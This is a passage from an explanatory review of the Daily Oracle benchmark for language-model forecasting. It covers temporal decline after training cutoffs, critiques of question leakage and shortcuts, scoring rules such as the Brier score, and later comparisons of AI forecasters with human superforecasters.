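Splitting the gains by date gives stronger evidence that the age of the training data matters. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's Macro-F1 before the extra training, after one pass through the new text, and after three rounds of training, each on six months of text.

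| Date of questions | Original model | One pass | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.538 | 0.535 |
| January–June 2024 | 0.482 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| July–December 2024 | 0.505 | 0.554 | 0.545 |
| January–June 2025 | 0.507 | 0.591 | 0.589 |

The gain from one pass grows from 0.002 on the oldest questions to 0.084 on the newest. Harder questions cannot easily explain this, because both versions of the model answered the same ones. The updated model did best on the questions from 2025. The original model scored lowest on questions from the first half of 2024, so it did not decline steadily after its cutoff. The question-writing models changed in October 2024, which may have affected the later scores.

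Newer text did not help every model this much. Llama-3.1-8B originally got 74% of old True/False questions right and 64% of new ones. After the extra training, it got 73% and 66%, so most of the gap remained. There may have been too little new text, since the model had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 2,500 times as many. Öncel and colleagues suspect that models with more training relative to their size learn less from an update, but the correlation across six models is not statistically significant.

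### Why models go out of date

Research on web text supports the idea that facts are not the only thing in a model that goes out of date. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum trained a separate small model on each year's web pages and tested it on every other year's. They subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year from each model's prediction error, to correct for some years being harder to predict. The remaining error grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years, and was larger when a model predicted later text than when it predicted earlier text.

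The web pages themselves became longer and more repetitive, and their topics and grammar shifted. Some of these changes came from how the pages were collected. The sharpest change in topics was in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind these collections, began to visit many more websites. A model can therefore get worse at predicting the text of later years for reasons unrelated to the news. Prediction error reflects both facts and style, so this experiment does not show which of them lowers accuracy on Daily Oracle.

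Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated models month by month with 114 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024. Programming answers on Stack Overflow went out of date faster than answers about mathematics, and news pages faster than Wikipedia. Models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia facts only after training on web pages from years later. That fits the gains on old questions that Öncel and colleagues found. It could also help explain why accuracy on Daily Oracle starts to fall before the cutoff, because there may not yet be many web pages about the latest events when developers collect the training data.

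The two studies differ on how much models forget. Öncel and colleagues saw almost no overall loss on old questions, which they attribute to training on old pages again. Li and colleagues also kept pages that reappeared in later months, yet their models became much worse at predicting old web text unless the researchers mixed in older data. Their updates covered eleven years instead of a year and a half, which may explain the difference. Forgetting was also milder for Wikipedia facts than for web text in general, and Daily Oracle's questions are about facts. With older data mixed in, the updated models nearly matched models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation.

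Recent text does not fully solve the problem, though. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compared models on social-media tasks such as recognising names and sorting posts by topic. Models whose pretraining text covered the test period still benefited from labelled examples from that period, about as much as models with older text did. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to update models without new text by predicting their future parameters from earlier versions, for example by averaging those versions or continuing their recent direction of change. None of the methods consistently did better than using the latest version.

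## How sound the questions are, and how later forecasting tests differ

Daily Oracle can only measure forecasting if its questions could have been forecast, and GPT-3.5 was used to filter most of them for this. To check the filter, Dai and colleagues had four people score a random sample of 30 True/False and 30 multiple-choice questions on the same seven principles, using the same instructions. The filter's total score and the people's average score led to the same accept-or-reject decision on 85% of the questions.

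With only 60 questions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 92%. The paper describes the sample as a subset of Daily Oracle. If that means the finished dataset, the filter had already accepted all 60 questions, and the human reviewers would have rejected nine of them.

The four people agreed much less with each other, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 over the seven principles. Kappa is (P − C)/(1 − C), where P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

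| Principle | Agreement among people (kappa) | Filter matches people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer | 0.11 | 96.7% |
| Non-answerability beforehand | 0.02 | 83.3% |
| No information leakage | 0.33 | 86.7% |
| Objectivity | 0.66 | 98.3% |
| Clear time element | 0.21 | 90.0% |
| Public interest | 0.18 | 88.3% |
| Non-obviousness | 0.29 | 83.3% |

Kappa can be low even when people mostly agree. Suppose people each give 90% of questions the top score and 10% the middle one. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11. Something similar probably happened with correctness, where most questions may have received full marks. If so, the right-hand column is less impressive, because a filter that gave every question full marks could match people's average most of the time.

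The agreement score of 0.02 for non-answerability is more worrying, because this principle separates a forecasting question from a memory test. If four people cannot consistently tell which questions could not be answered beforehand, the filter's 83% match with their average is poor evidence that the filter can. The overlapping grades on the scoring scale may partly explain the low agreement.

### Questions nobody would have asked

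Paleka and colleagues audited several forecasting benchmarks, including Daily Oracle. They object mainly that its questions are written from news articles, which report what happened and rarely mention what did not. A question can therefore contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. They appear, for example, in two Daily Oracle questions whose answer is Yes. One asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on one block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. The other asks whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic would grow to several brands and 133,500 cases.

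Paleka and colleagues estimate that such questions make up over 90% of the dataset, though they call this judgement subjective. The estimate looks too high for the multiple-choice questions. The samples that Dai and colleagues published include questions about the starting price of a new Google phone and Apple's share price gain by the end of June 2024, which people do ask about in advance. But Dai and colleagues chose which questions to publish, so these may be better than average.

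Other questions are missing because no article existed to write them from. For example, a forecaster in 2024 could have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the correct answer would be zero, but journalists would mostly have stopped writing about it by the end of that quarter. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks events that never occur.

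Overly specific questions can also make a True/False score a poor measure of forecasting skill. Before the event, the sensible answer to the Omira Street question was No, because a body was very unlikely to turn up on that block in those few days. If most questions were like this, an excellent forecaster would answer No almost every time and get only about half of them right. The models' decline to roughly 50% would then show that they no longer remembered the outcomes, but not that they forecast badly.

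### What a small classifier could answer

Odd details in a question can also hint that the answer is Yes, as in the Pompeii example. To measure how much such shortcuts help, Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones. It received no news articles, and its pretraining data predated the outcomes.

It still reached accuracies of up to 80% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The 80% figure comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives "over 80%" for binary (Yes/No) questions and refers to the appendix for details. Both may be true, since the appendix says accuracy was high on "even" the four-option questions, but it gives no separate Yes/No result. The difference matters because 80% is much further above chance with four options than with two.

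Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in Daily Oracle, averaged at most 78% on multiple-choice questions in any year, and it scored 62% in 2024. The comparison is not entirely fair, because DeBERTa was trained on other Daily Oracle questions and Claude was not. The comparison shows that the questions contain strong shortcuts, but not how much the tested models used them.

The wrong options probably give models a shortcut. Dai and colleagues suggest that models beat chance by more on multiple-choice questions partly because the invented options may be less likely to happen than the true answer. The position of the correct option may be another shortcut. DeBERTa had to predict a letter from A to D, so it would have benefited if one letter was correct more often than the others. Paleka and colleagues describe balancing the Yes and No answers before training, but they don't mention balancing the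 letters.

The balance of Yes and No answers also affects Daily Oracle's own scores. The filter could have removed more questions with one answer than the other. In the worst case, if GPT-4 always wrote one of each, as instructed, and all of the missing 23% had the same answer, the remaining questions would split about 65 to 35. The real split is probably much closer to even. Still, a 55 to 45 split would let a model score 55% by always giving the more common answer, and a split that shifted over the years would distort the accuracy curves. Counting the answers by month in the released data would show the actual split and whether it shifted.

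### Why accuracy is a weak score for forecasts

Accuracy doesn't account for how confident a forecaster is. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance to events that happen 60% of the time, and another gives them 99%. Both count as predicting Yes, so both are right 60% of the time, but the second is overconfident, which would make their advice dangerous.

The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of Yes and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the true chance is t, the expected score is t(1 − t) + (p − t)². The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second is zero only if the forecaster states the true chance. In the example, the expected score is 0.24 for the forecaster who says 60% and about 0.39 for the one who says 99%.

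Accuracy is also almost useless for rare events. A forecaster who always says No when asked whether a huge earthquake will strike this year will be right nearly every time, even if they can't tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, can also undervalue skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on all the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who answers 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others gets a better score, about 0.10. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a logarithmic score and calibration, which checks whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

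None of these scores would fix Daily Oracle's shortcuts, because a model that uses a giveaway detail can assign 99% probability to the right answer and get an excellent Brier score.

### Are questions from forecasting platforms better?

Dai and colleagues defend machine-written questions by pointing to faults in the questions on forecasting platforms. Of the 50 platform questions they sampled, 28% were well defined, 26% had no clear time limit, 20% were too personal (such as one about the user's own chess rating), and 26% were ill-defined in other ways.

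But that sample came from the raw collection, and researchers normally filter such questions before using them. Halawi and colleagues, who gathered the collection, kept 5,516 of its 17,477 resolved True/False questions. Dai and colleagues therefore tested models on both sets, using the 12,438 raw questions and 3,232 filtered ones that remained after they balanced the Yes and No answers. Accuracy fluctuated on both sets, with no clear trend over time.

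They blame poor questions, limited coverage of the early years and a changing mix of subjects, with more sports questions in later years. They criticize FreshBench, a set of 2,769 questions from the platform Good Judgment Open, on similar grounds. FreshBench covers only January 2023 to August 2024, and its creators reported large swings in accuracy soon after models were released.

These are good reasons why a real decline might not show up in platform questions. But the test does not show that there was one, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Daily Oracle's main result. Alternatively, the decline may be larger on news questions because they ask about small details that a model either remembers or doesn't.

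Platform questions can leak their answers too. One question in Halawi and colleagues' collection asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. A model that knows the question had resolved by early 2024 can infer that the answer is Yes, because it could not resolve No until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset had resolved early in this way. But platform questions gave DeBERTa much less help, and it reached only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, two of the largest platforms.

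### Could shortcuts explain the decline?

Shortcuts arguably raise a model's accuracy without causing it to decline over time. Suppose a model can answer 30% of questions through shortcuts every year, and its accuracy on the rest falls from 70% to 50%. Its overall accuracy then falls from 79% to 65%, a drop of 14 points instead of 20, so shortcuts make the decline look smaller than it is.

This argument fails if the share of questions with shortcuts changes over time. That share could change when a different model writes the questions, and Daily Oracle switched models in October 2024. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with improved prompts and a newer model, DeepSeek V3, DeBERTa answered only 55% of the four-option questions correctly. They changed the model and the prompts together, so the effect of each is unknown, but the number of shortcuts depends on how the questions are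 made.

It also fails if a shortcut depends on current knowledge. Ruling out an implausible candidate, for example, requires knowledge of who the candidates are. As the news gets newer, a model's training data covers fewer of the names and events, so the shortcut works less often. Some of the measured decline would then come from a weaker ability to spot bad options.

Comparisons between models are less reliable than the trend in a single model's accuracy, because some models may be better than others at using shortcuts. Researchers could test the main assumption, that shortcuts stayed about equally common over time, by plotting DeBERTa's accuracy month by month. A flat line would support it, at least for shortcuts that a small classifier can find.

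### How later tests avoid these faults

Writing a question before anyone knows the outcome is the surest way to keep the outcome out of it. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts from models and people on unresolved events and scores them once the outcomes are known. It takes some questions from forecasting platforms and generates others from databases with fixed templates, such as whether a company's share price will have risen by a certain date.

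Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench than in other benchmarks, but they criticise its mix of questions. In the version they examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts. A model can also look up a platform's current forecast and copy it, which makes a comparison with human forecasters circular. ForecastBench uses questions that are still unresolved, so researchers have to wait for results. They also cannot test a new model on events from 2020 this way, so the method cannot produce a five-year curve like Daily Oracle's.

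In January 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, presented a system that had also generated its questions, 1,499 of them, months before resolving them, and it reported Brier scores. A question writer working this way cannot include details of an event that has not happened yet, so it would have no reason to ask about a body on Omira Street.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) is closer to Daily Oracle. Its dataset, OpenForesight, also consists of questions written from past news, but its creators removed leaked answers and used the questions to train forecasting models. The questions are open-ended, so models have no wrong options to rule out.

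Shortcuts do more harm in training than in testing, because training rewards a model for finding them, as DeBERTa did. Paleka and colleagues describe another problem with training on past events. If a model first learns who won an election, it can work out that the winner also won their party's primary, so a later question about the primary no longer teaches it to forecast. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

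OracleProto (2026) addresses a different leak by controlling what a model can retrieve. Ordinary search engines are unreliable for backtesting, even when they restrict results by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, among pages from January to September 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Search engines may also rank old pages by what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

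Daily Oracle's keyword search does well on this point because it was not trained on later events. Paleka and colleagues recommend such simple methods, though they warn that these may find articles that are less useful.

### How AI forecasters compare with people now

Daily Oracle has no human scores, so it cannot show whether its models were better or worse than people. ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in October 2025 was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The median forecast of the general public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

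The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a sense of how models have improved since Daily Oracle's tests. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, a few months after the one Daily Oracle tested, scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later (lower is better). The Institute projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

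They seem to have done so sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, while Daily Oracle's models had to answer with a single word or letter.

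ForecastBench scores questions from platforms, which it calls market questions, separately from those it generates from databases. Database questions suit models because it helps to look up figures and work out how often something has happened before. Market questions more often concern one-off events and need more judgement. In April 2026, superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out. By July, Cassi's system had become the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

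Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the Institute compares steadily improving systems with human forecasts collected only once, in 2024. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute makes the same point in its own caveats. The people and the newest systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

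In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) raised another problem with the market questions, which is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. According to Dominus, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than that price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than staying close to the market price.

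Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having people and AI bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

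Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes slightly further and writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Most of these forecasters are specialised systems, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. It is less clear how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The summer tournament is better evidence that AI forecasters equal the best people than that they beat them, because people took the top four places when Wilson ranked its participants individually.
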